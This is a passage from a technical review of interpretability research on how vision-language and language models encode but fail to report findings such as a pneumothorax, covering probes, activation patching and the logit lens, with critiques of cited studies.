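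Let *M* be 1 if the probe finds evidence for the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. *X* is the original photograph, *X*₊ the version with blurred surroundings and *X*₋ the noisy one. All the probabilities are over the model's errors on the originals:

$$1-\frac{P(M(X)=0)}{P(M(X_-)=0)}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{P(M(X)=1)}{P(M(X_+)=1)}$$

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the probe finds evidence in 80 of them. It finds evidence in 20 of the noisy versions and in 90 of the versions with blurred surroundings.

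For the lower bound, assume that when evidence is missing, the probe detects none at least 80% of the time, as it does on the noisy photographs. It detected no evidence in 20 of the originals, so at most 20/0.8 = 25 errors lack the evidence and at least 75 are utilisation failures. For the upper bound, assume that when evidence is present, the probe detects it at least 90% of the time. It detected evidence in 80 of the originals, so at most 80/0.9, or about 89, of the errors contain it.

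The published lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is missing as when the photograph is noisy. This assumption is reasonable because the noise leaves the object recognisable, so some noisy photographs still yield evidence. The probe should find nothing even more often when the evidence is gone.

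But noise can also remove cues that cause false detections. Suppose a photograph shows a banana in light too dim to show its colour. The shape is still recognisable, and bananas are usually yellow, so the probe may rank "yellow" above the other colours anyway. Noise obscures the shape too, and the probe then correctly detects no colour. In such cases the probe makes more false detections on real photographs than on noisy ones, so the lower bound is too high.

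The published figures imply that the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's noisy photographs and 77% of Qwen's. If the probe recognised truly missing evidence only 40% of the time, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61% and Qwen's to 25%. So the claim that most errors are utilisation failures is fairly safe for LLaVA but less so for Qwen.

The assumption behind the upper bound could also fail, because blurring removes clutter that might keep the probe from detecting real evidence. That would matter less, because the case for widespread utilisation failures depends on the lower bound, and blurring raised detection for LLaVA only to 88.8%, which gives an upper bound of roughly 95%.

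An intervention provides evidence that doesn't depend on the edited photographs. Veikherman and colleagues multiplied the attention weights from the question's words to the object's patches by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of the others, but it made just under 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

The twofold difference supports the diagnosis, but three-quarters of the supposed utilisation failures remained, and some of the 12% may be cases where VELens failed to detect evidence that was there. The method also requires someone to mark the object first, so it cannot be used on a pneumothorax that everyone has missed.

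### Good encoders behind bad answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion more than a year earlier in *Hidden in plain sight*, which is unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Yan and colleagues. They tested vision-language models on six tasks that depend more on vision than on knowledge, such as deciding which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The models often scored at chance even though their vision encoders contained the information needed.

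Fu and colleagues then tested whether the information degrades as it passes through the model. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder alone, so degradation was not the main problem. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They concluded that the bottleneck was the language model's ability to interpret what it received. This study, too, measures wrong answers to direct questions.

How well the language model preserves visual information depends on the task. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the information needed to separate an image into regions builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. A probe on the last layer alone could miss information that was readable in the middle layers.

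Attention patterns are weaker evidence of the same kind. *Seeing but Not Believing* found that deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the model answers incorrectly, but the model may still fail to extract the relevant fact from that region.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reports one of the widest gaps between what models encode and what they report. On 83 examples, probes on the vision encoders distinguished altered images from clean ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the models' answers rarely changed. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers had chosen those examples for how little one model's answers responded to alterations. Detecting an alteration is also easier than determining how it affects the correct answer.

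An experiment from October 2026 shows how training can help find where information is lost. Researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B two opposite views of objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each colour. The model got every count right for only 3.0% of the objects. A probe on the visual tokens as they enter the language model got every count right for 65.0%.

Unlike the model, the probe had been trained on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model on 800 similar objects and left the vision encoder unchanged, its score rose to 68.6%. The encoder's output therefore already contained enough information, but the original model couldn't turn it into counts. That is different from counting the blocks correctly and then failing to report the result.

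The fine-tuned model didn't always use its new ability either. When asked which colours were most common, it answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the images and 74.2% of the time when given its own counts as text. These are again direct questions, but the result resembles an omission in one respect because the model could produce the relevant facts under one prompt but used them poorly under another.

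Having a word for something also seems to help. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models do much better on things they can name, although probes find enough information in both cases. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. This can't explain why a medical model would leave out a pneumothorax, which it has a word for, but it may matter for subtle appearances without a standard name.

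### When a probe finds nothing

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) tested three models of 13 to 32 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about documents. They asked whether a misspelled word matched the word in the picture, whether a region in a red box was a title, and whether a certain colour marked the lowest value in a chart. For every model and task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

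Several features of the study make that gap look larger. The researchers kept only questions that a smaller Qwen model had answered incorrectly, which removed 78% of the candidates and probably left questions that were unusually hard for the larger Qwen model they tested. They trained the probes on about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task and reported results from the best layer. They compared the probes with the model's written answers without first correcting for any tendency in those answers to favour yes or no. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that if such a correction closes the gap, the gap is not evidence of a deeper failure.

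Probes on the image tokens mostly stayed near 50%, which is chance. The label they had to predict, "yes" or "no", depends on the question as well as the image. The same picture of the word "Spencerian" gets a "yes" if the question contains "Spencerian" and a "no" if it contains "Spencerlan". The image comes first, so its tokens can't encode which question will follow. The models could therefore still have encoded useful information about the images.

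Kawasaki and colleagues suggest this explanation and one other. They averaged the hidden states of all the image tokens before training the probe, which can dilute a small detail. Averaging would also matter for a pneumothorax that appears only as a faint line at the top of one lung. A probe for pneumothorax should predict a property of the image ("there is air around the lung") rather than the answer to a question, and read the tokens from the relevant region separately.

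### A pneumothorax that models deny

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026), Kale and Bajwa showed open models 864 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax, and asked directly whether there was evidence of one. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL answered "no" every time, often explaining that the lungs were fully expanded. Qwen still failed under four prompts and at full image resolution. A version of Qwen ten times larger found only 4% of the cases.

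Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it at the output. They trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden state, just before the answer, and also measured how well the yes-no margin ranked the X-rays:

| Model | Pneumothoraces found | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Probe AUC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.891 |
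| Lingshu 7B | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.716 |

(The first three columns of figures come from the ChestX-ray14 dataset. The last comes from SIIM-ACR, where radiologists outlined each pneumothorax.)

On the first dataset, the probes for the two failing models did slightly worse than the models' own margins, so the probes found no sign of information that the output lacked. These models apparently had a weak signal and a threshold that always produced "no". Moving the threshold would help little, because a margin with an AUC of 0.586 barely separates the two groups.

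The probes may have detected chest tubes rather than the pneumothorax itself. Doctors use these tubes to drain the air, and many of the positive X-rays in ChestX-ray14 show one. When Kale and Bajwa kept only the 92 positives without a visible tube, the AUC fell to 0.41 and 0.42 for the failing models and to about 0.6 for the working ones.

They regard the second dataset as decisive because a radiologist's outline shows that the pneumothorax was there. The higher AUCs, 0.72 and 0.75, suggest that the failing models encode something. But an outlined image may also show a drain, which the probe could have used. Repeating the test on outlined cases without drains would be more convincing.

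The study measures wrong answers to direct questions. If a model answers "no" every time it is asked about a pneumothorax that is present, it fails the reportability control, so leaving a pneumothorax out of a nodule report wouldn't count as an omission.

On other medical images, there was no gap between what a model encoded and what it reported. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared images with lesions digitally erased to images with control edits around the lesion. The trained model's answers separated the two about as well as its hidden states did, so its remaining errors seem to come from perception.

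### Findings missing from CT reports

A chest CT scan often shows several abnormalities, and a report should mention all of them. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Describe*, gave five medical models the same scans from CT-RATE, a public collection with labels for 18 findings. They asked about each finding separately, then requested a comprehensive report. This measures omissions, since a model can leave a finding out of its report without denying it.

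*Recall* is the share of real findings that a model identifies, and *precision* is the share of its positive claims that are correct. Both are percentages here, averaged over the 18 findings:

| Model | Recall when asked | Precision when asked | Recall in report | Precision in report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 85.0 | 22.7 | 18.1 | 37.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 27.9 | 33.7 | 12.4 | 39.4 |
| Lingshu 7B | 59.3 | 27.5 | 5.4 | 28.6 |
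| HuluMed 7B | 87.2 | 33.4 | 15.4 | 52.5 |
| RadSight 8B | 66.8 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 43.9 |

HuluMed's recall drops from 87.2% when it answers questions to 15.4% when it writes reports, but about two-thirds of its positive answers were wrong. A model that answers "yes" too often will seem to find many things that its reports omit.

Wang and colleagues compare the two tasks by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each finding and then averages over the findings. All five models scored higher when asked about the findings, by 6.9 to 25.0 points. However, a model can still raise its macro-F1 by answering "yes" indiscriminately. *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation via Language-Free Visual Grafting and Zone-Constrained Compression* (Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues, 2026) lists how common each finding is in the CT-RATE validation scans. Those counts imply that a program that answered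 "yes" to every question would get a macro-F1 of about 31%. CT-CHAT got 31.4%, so its answers are poor evidence that it had recognised anything.

RadSight provides the best evidence for a real gap. It identified more than twice as many findings when asked about them one at a time, yet its precision was nearly the same in both tasks.

Wang and colleagues also built a model of their own to find out what would improve the reports. They trained an image encoder, froze it, and then trained the connector and a language model in several ways. Recall depended heavily on how they divided up the task:

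| How the model learned to write reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report directly from the scan | 15.1 | 37.6 |
| List of abnormal findings first, then the report | 39.0 | 45.7 |
| List and report for one body region at a time | 42.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, with only that region's visual tokens | 54.2 | 55.6 |

Every row used the same encoder, so the information needed to reach 42.8% was already in the encoder's output when the simplest method reached only 15.1%. Precision rose along with recall, so the improved models were not merely claiming more findings.

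This indicates that much of the loss occurs after the encoder. It doesn't show that the first model's language model had registered the missing findings, because the researchers retrained the connector and the language model each time. The better versions also learned from explicit lists of findings, which may have taught them to recognise abnormalities that the first version did not.

The model that first made a list included 48.1% of the real findings in the list (counted over all findings together) and 47.3% in the report that followed, so few were lost between the two. While writing the list, it directed 14.4% of its attention to the scan, compared with 5.0% for the model that wrote reports directly.

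Ordinary radiology reports may teach models to leave things out. Bumgardner and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the text in these reports describes normal anatomy. A language model can learn to write such sentences without using the scan, and in their early experiments, their model soon produced fluent descriptions of healthy chests. Training only on descriptions of abnormal findings raised the macro-F1 from 0.304 to 0.427.

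Their final model scored 0.429. A linear probe on its visual tokens scored 0.495, so the reports still expressed somewhat less than the probe could decode. This difference is much smaller than the recall gaps Wang and colleagues found, perhaps because this model's training targeted the problem.

### Some findings are weak from the start

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, trained linear probes on the output of several CT encoders, before any language model was involved. The AUCs varied greatly between findings:

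| Finding | CT-CLIP | FVLM | ViSD-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Large abnormalities were easy to detect, but nodules were hard. If a report omits fluid around the lung, the encoder had probably still captured it, but it may have captured little about an omitted nodule. The 18 labels don't include pneumothorax, so these results can't show how easy it would be to detect.

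The encoders compress an entire scan or organ into one vector, and a nodule a few millimetres wide contributes very little to it. A probe on separate image patches might find more. But the language model in this study received only five such vectors for each scan, so it could not use any detail lost in the compression when writing the report.

Liang and colleagues argue that the visual input is the main bottleneck, partly because 90% of the variation in CT-CLIP's averaged output lies along only 2 of 512 directions. But a probe on those two directions reached an average AUC of only 0.552, while a probe on the less variable half of the directions reached 0.746. The medical information was mostly in the small variations, so how few directions hold most of the variation is weak evidence of how much the encoder captured.

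Their other reason is that replacing an 8-billion-parameter language model with a 70-billion-parameter one didn't improve the reports. That is also weak evidence, because a larger model trained the same way may learn to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues showed that changing the training can help a great deal without a better encoder, although their encoder was a different one.

### Findings that nobody asked about

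The CT models were given an open instruction to write a comprehensive report, so their omissions differ from those Shin measured under narrow instructions.

Fedzechkina and colleagues come closest to the narrow case, since their probe detected a person the question hadn't mentioned. But the models had to answer in one word, so leaving the person out wasn't a failure.

Shin's images of stars and discs on lungs made a real omission possible, but the models were closed. With an open model that processes the image before the instruction, researchers would not need a probe to show that the model encodes the star while counting ribs. If the model reliably reports the star when asked to describe everything, and doesn't report one on matching images without it, the hidden states of the visual tokens must contain that information. Those states are the same when the model is asked to count ribs, because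 the instruction comes after the image.

The image patches might encode only a bright shape with sharp corners, which the model identifies as a star when the instruction makes it relevant. A probe trained to recognise stars on some images and tested on others could show how far the model had got in identifying the star before it received the instruction.

Either way, the difference between the two answers must arise after the visual tokens. Comparing probes at the last position before the answer would show whether the star is still decodable there while the model counts ribs. Patching the visual tokens could test whether the star information affects the count.

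## Does the information affect the output, and can activation patching restore the report?

A probe might show that the star on a lung is still decodable while a model counts ribs, but not whether the star affects the count. To find out, researchers have to change the model's computation and see whether the output changes. Veikherman and colleagues did this by increasing the model's attention to part of an image. Activation patching is more general, because it copies hidden states from one run of a model into another.

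### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains activation patching with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the second prompt again and replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", replacing that state was enough to change the answer.

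The paired texts from the probe design suit activation patching because the two texts in each pair have the same length, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. In one pair, for example, the urgent text describes a growing pneumothorax and the calm text describes a shrinking one.

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the urgent text and the researcher saves its hidden states.
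2. In the *corrupted run*, the model processes the calm text under the same instruction.
3. In the *patched run*, the model processes the calm text again, but at one layer and one position the researcher substitutes the saved state from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The output also has to become a number, *m*. For a report, this can be the log-probability of a fixed sentence, such as "There is also a finding that needs urgent attention", after the same nodule paragraph. The normalised restoration score is

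$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative score means the patch made the sentence less likely than in the corrupted run.

Suppose *m* is −2 in the clean run, −10 in the corrupted run and −4 in the patched run (the numbers are invented). The score is (−4 + 10)/(−2 + 10) = 0.75. With probabilities instead of log-probabilities, the three values are about 0.135, 0.00005 and 0.018, and the score for the same patch is only about 0.14. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same measure.

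### Patches that have to work

Some patches restore the output no matter how the model handles the finding. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the states at every position of one layer gives exactly the clean result, because the later layers then receive nothing from the corrupted run. Replacing the last layer's state at the last position does the same, because that state alone determines the next token. By the same reasoning, a patch must succeed if it covers every position where the two runs differ.

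A patch at one position in one layer can fail because later layers still have access to the other positions. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two film reviews differed in two words. Patching either word alone at an early layer moved the model's verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer.

Patches with a guaranteed result are useful for testing the code, but they provide no evidence about the model. Replacing a whole layer should give a score of exactly 1, and replacing a state with itself should give exactly 0.

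### Does a state carry the finding?

The first design for studying an omission keeps the instruction fixed and changes only the finding. Under the open instruction, patching activations at the words that differ should restore the report of the emergency when done in early layers, before attention has moved much information to other positions. In later layers, the patches that work should be nearer the end of the prompt. A map of the scores by layer and position shows where the information travels.

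Under the narrow instruction, there may be no difference for patching to restore. If the fixed sentence is equally improbable after both texts, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless. The researcher should therefore compare the two unpatched narrow runs first. If the model writes the same nodule report with the same probabilities for both texts, that alone shows that the finding has no overall effect on the report.

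The researcher can then use an open run to test what the narrow run's states contain. The states over the description of the pneumothorax are saved from a narrow run on the urgent text and patched into an open run on the calm text. If the model now reports an emergency, the narrow run's states contained enough information to produce that report. This test is useful only if the instruction comes before the description, since otherwise those states are the same under both instructions. The two instructions also need the same number of tokens to keep the positions aligned. In the first few layers, the patch would succeed trivially, because the states there encode little more than the words. Success in the middle layers is more informative, although the open run's remaining layers could still compute the urgency from the patched states.

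### Visual information that a model carries but doesn't use

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, applied the first design to images. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. In one test, they took the hidden states of the question's tokens from one run and put them into the other at every layer, so that the question's tokens pointed to one answer and the image tokens to another. These are the shares of answers that followed the question's tokens:

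| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

When the model names an object, it apparently takes the answer directly from the image tokens, although the question tokens also contain it. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and patched in the question tokens' hidden states from a run with the real picture. The model still correctly identified every drawn shape and 81.9% of the objects in photographs.

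So the question's tokens carry visual information that the model can use but normally doesn't. Similarly, when the model is asked about a nodule, the states of the question's tokens could carry information about a pneumothorax. If a patch got the model to report the pneumothorax, that would show only that the model can use the information in those states, not that it normally does.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a route doesn't matter because blocking it doesn't reduce accuracy. Salazar and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the image tokens, the direct route the model normally uses to name objects. Accuracy didn't fall because the model switched to the information in the question's tokens.

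The wording of the prompt also affected the route the information took. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question's tokens began to influence object naming. A model might therefore route information about the same pneumothorax differently under an open instruction than under a narrow one. The study used one-word answers and patched only pairs that the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't show how these routes work in a long report.

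### Letter counts that fade before the answer

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a case where models seem to encode an answer and then lose it. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model they examined at several positions, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer.

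Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer to find where the correct count becomes less likely. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-last layer shifted about 4% of the probability away from the correct count. The last layer's attention shifted another 9% and its feed-forward part 8%. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the shift, about 7.5%, came from the last feed-forward part. The researchers conclude that these late components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

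The evidence for suppression is weaker than this suggests. The lens analysis covered about 100 examples that the model got wrong, so the wrong count had to move ahead of the right one at some layer. Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" to almost everything. A general preference for "1", much like the constant YES in the logic tests, would produce the same pattern, and the same components would help the model whenever the correct answer is 1. Running the lens on examples where the correct answer is 1 would test this.

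The patching experiments didn't settle the question either. The researchers changed the letter, the word or both, then patched clean states into the corrupted run. In Qwen2.5-3B, restoration through the attention heads was mostly below 5% and scattered over many layers. One late head instead reduced the preference for the correct count by 10 to 15%. But the researchers patched only pairs in which the clean run favoured the correct count, so these results don't cover the failures they examined with the lens.

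The probes may also have done some of the counting. They trained on about a thousand words for each count, and a linear probe can add up features that encode a word's spelling. The study is good evidence that the models contain the information needed for counting, but it doesn't show that they counted the letters and then discarded the result.

### A search for one layer that restores the answer

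In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (March 2026, revised July), Marín tested whether patching any single layer would restore a correct answer. The model processed 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. It processed each question once with the correct single-token continuation and once with an incorrect one. Marín then copied the state at each layer from the correct run into the incorrect run and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered.

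For LLaMA-2 13B, average recovery was about 0 at every depth. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 (standard deviation 0.96) on questions that required specialist knowledge, and no group of layers stood out. StableLM-2 1.6B recovered fully at every layer, including the first, which Marín regards as a software fault and excludes the model. From the other two models, Marín concludes that no single layer restores the answer, which would fit a process spread over many layers.

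This conclusion has a problem. As Marín describes the test, the two inputs differ only in their last token, so the states at earlier positions are identical. Patching the last position replaces everything that differs, so recovery should be 1 at every layer, including the first. StableLM's average is close to 1, but its results vary too much between questions, since the patch should work every time. The results for the other two models suggest that their patches didn't work as intended.

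Alternatively, the continuations may have been longer than one token, like the examples in the paper's appendix, in which case full recovery would no longer be guaranteed. Until someone repeats the test with a patch that passes the basic checks, the result is weak evidence about whether patching one layer can restore an answer.

### From an open instruction to a narrow one

The second design for studying an omission keeps the text fixed and changes the instruction. The researcher saves the hidden state at the last token before the report in an open run, patches it into the narrow run at the same point, and checks whether the model now reports the pneumothorax.

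The result alone doesn't show whether the patch supplied the finding or an intention to report everything of note. The intention could be enough without the finding, because the description is still in the context and the model can use it while writing.

Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that a model can represent a choice before it represents how to express it. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. Just after the last option, the probes could identify which option the model would choose, but they could identify its letter only later, near the point where the model answers. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the early signal still followed the option's content, while the late signal followed its letter. In an open run, the model's state just before the report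 could likewise contain a finding, a plan to mention it, or both.

Mixing texts can separate the two:

| Text in the open run | Text in the narrow run | Report after the patch | What the patch supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free air under the diaphragm | Pneumothorax | Mentions the pneumothorax | Intention to report |
| Free air under the diaphragm | Pneumothorax | Mentions free air | The finding |
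| Pneumothorax | No urgent finding | Mentions a pneumothorax | The finding |
| No urgent finding | Pneumothorax | Mentions the pneumothorax | Intention to report |

(All the texts also describe a nodule.)

If the patched model mentions both free air and the pneumothorax, the state probably carried both the finding and the intention to report. Shin found that broader answers left less out, so a patch might work merely by making the report longer. To test this, another control uses the state from a run in which the model was asked for a very long report on the nodule.

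If patching in the intention alone restores the pneumothorax to the report, the narrow run's states over the description held enough information to report it. This wouldn't show that the model had judged the finding urgent before the patch, since it could have done so afterwards. If patching works only with states that contain the pneumothorax, the narrow run probably failed to carry the finding to the point where the report begins.

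### Patching away a ban on a word

The closest published experiment to the second design concerns forbidden words. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is". Each prompt had a version that told the model not to use the expected word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

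For 250 of the prompts, Rana took the hidden state just before the answer from the run without the ban and patched it into the run with the ban. In half of them, the model's most probable answer obeyed the ban. The table shows how the patch changed the probability of the forbidden word:

| Layers | Model had obeyed | Model had disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
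| 20–23 | up 0.01–0.06 | down 0.05–0.14 |
| 24–25 | up 0.02–0.07 | down 0.14–0.15 |
| 26–27 | up 0.24–0.38 | down 0.11–0.14 |

Rana concludes that the late layers carry the ban's effect. The largest figure, +0.38 at layer 27, is weak support for this because layer 27 is the last layer. Patching it replaces one run's output with the other's, so +0.38 is the average difference between the two outputs.

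When the model had obeyed the ban, patching at layer 25 restored little of the word's probability. The last two layers could still use the ban at its original position in the prompt and apparently applied it again. Most of the suppression therefore seems to happen in those two layers. Patching only a layer's attention output had much smaller effects than patching the full state, at most 0.10 in either direction.

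When the model had disobeyed, the patch made the forbidden word less likely, so the ban had on average made it more likely. Naming a word to forbid it may sometimes prompt the model to use it. Selection also contributes, because Rana counted a prompt as a failure only if the forbidden word was the top answer under the ban, and this was more likely for prompts where the ban had raised the word's probability.

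This experiment has the same ambiguity as the omission design, because a state from the run without the ban may carry the word "Paris" or may only lack the prohibition. Patching in a state from a question about the capital of England would help to separate the two possibilities. If the model then answered "Paris", that would mean the patch had lifted the ban, and "London" would mean it had carried an answer. The experiment also differs from the nodule report because the ban names the word to avoid, while a narrow instruction does not mention a pneumothorax.

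The first version of the paper had a bug that let earlier patches contaminate later ones. Rana corrected it, reran all the experiments and added a check that the output doesn't change when nothing is patched.

### Right answers from unnatural states

Even a patch with no bugs can put a model into a state that it would never reach unpatched. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with natural states that fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a state √2 × *r* from the centre, outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it can activate a computation that natural inputs never trigger, and that computation may happen to produce the expected answer.

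The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of a state. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show why with a tiny network. The network turns an input *x* into the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. Since the second number is always 0, the output equals *x*. The first number has no effect on the output.

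Suppose we patch a run with input 1 using values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output that input 5 produces, although the network normally sends the signal through the third number alone.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Patching one trained direction in a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect of the patch fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried a signal the model uses, most of the effect should have remained.

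Researchers often find such directions with *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer. On one benchmark, its score was typically two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to a training objective that keeps rewarding larger effects. The excess largely disappeared when they trained the method to match the effect the network itself produces.

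Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. They planted extra pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on the test prompts but could influence the answer after an intervention. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the successes of distributed alignment search depended mainly on those pathways. Two common measures of how far a patched state lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying the false successes on this task.

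The problem seems rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions on GPT-2 and Pythia models. But when they barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B showed such signs.

For the pneumothorax, patching whole states first is safer. If patching a single trained direction then restores the report better than patching the whole state that contains it, the extra effect probably comes from training the direction.

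### What a null result shows

Sometimes the model's report stays the same when a researcher replaces the states that represent the pneumothorax with states from an input without one. The model may not have used those states, or later layers may have compensated for the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, when they disrupted the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete compensation across several models.

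A null result can also depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose the description contains two clues, air around the lung and a shifted windpipe, and the model mentions an emergency if it detects either one. Replacing the states for one clue in the urgent run changes nothing because the other clue is enough, but inserting the states for one clue into the calm run makes the model report an emergency. If the model needed both clues, replacing one would remove the report, and inserting one would change nothing.

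Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe the difference between the two tests as an *interaction*. Let *Y* be 1 if the model mentions the emergency and 0 if it doesn't. The first subscript shows whether the patched clue comes from the urgent text (1) or the calm one (0), and the second shows the same for the rest of the run:

$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{01}}_{\text{effect of removing}}=\underbrace{Y_{10}-Y_{00}}_{\text{effect of inserting}}+\text{interaction}$$

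If either clue is enough, this gives 0 = 1 + (−1). If the model needs both, it gives 1 = 0 + 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the distance between the two runs' states limits the interaction. When their prompts differed in a single word, the two tests ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts on another task, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Using nearly identical urgent and calm texts therefore makes a null result easier to interpret, though running both tests is still worthwhile.

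The researcher should also show that the method can detect an effect in the same narrow run. Patching the states that carry the nodule's size should change the size in the report. If it does, but patches for the pneumothorax change neither the text nor the token probabilities in either direction, even across several positions and layers at once, the pneumothorax finding probably has little effect on the report.

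A model could still have registered information even if patching doesn't change its answer. When Qwen3-VL-4B named objects in drawn pictures, patching the question's tokens never changed its answer, but those tokens were enough to identify every object once the picture was removed.

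## What separates facts a model can put into words from facts it only uses?

Activation patching can show that a model uses a fact, but not that the model could state it. A fluent speaker may always choose the right verb ending and still be unable to name the tense. Language models show a similar gap between using a fact and stating it. To measure this gap, researchers need to identify which words a hidden state makes a model ready to produce, whether or not it produces them.

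### The logit lens

A blogger called nostalgebraist proposed the *logit lens* in 2020. VELens and the letter-counting study both used it to apply the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at layer *ℓ*, *norm* is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and *W_U* is the unembedding matrix. The result is the probability the model would give each token if it produced its output directly from layer *ℓ*.

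The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. This is roughly true of neighbouring layers, because each layer only adds to the output of the one before, but it is less true of layers further apart. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the lens's readings are unreliable in early layers and biased towards certain tokens, and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

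The *tuned lens* trains a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output, which makes it good at predicting the answer but poor at showing the steps before it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared this method with the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of their prompts required the model to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens found "Mars", but it produced only meaningless fragments before the 58% mark.

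### Averaging over many contexts

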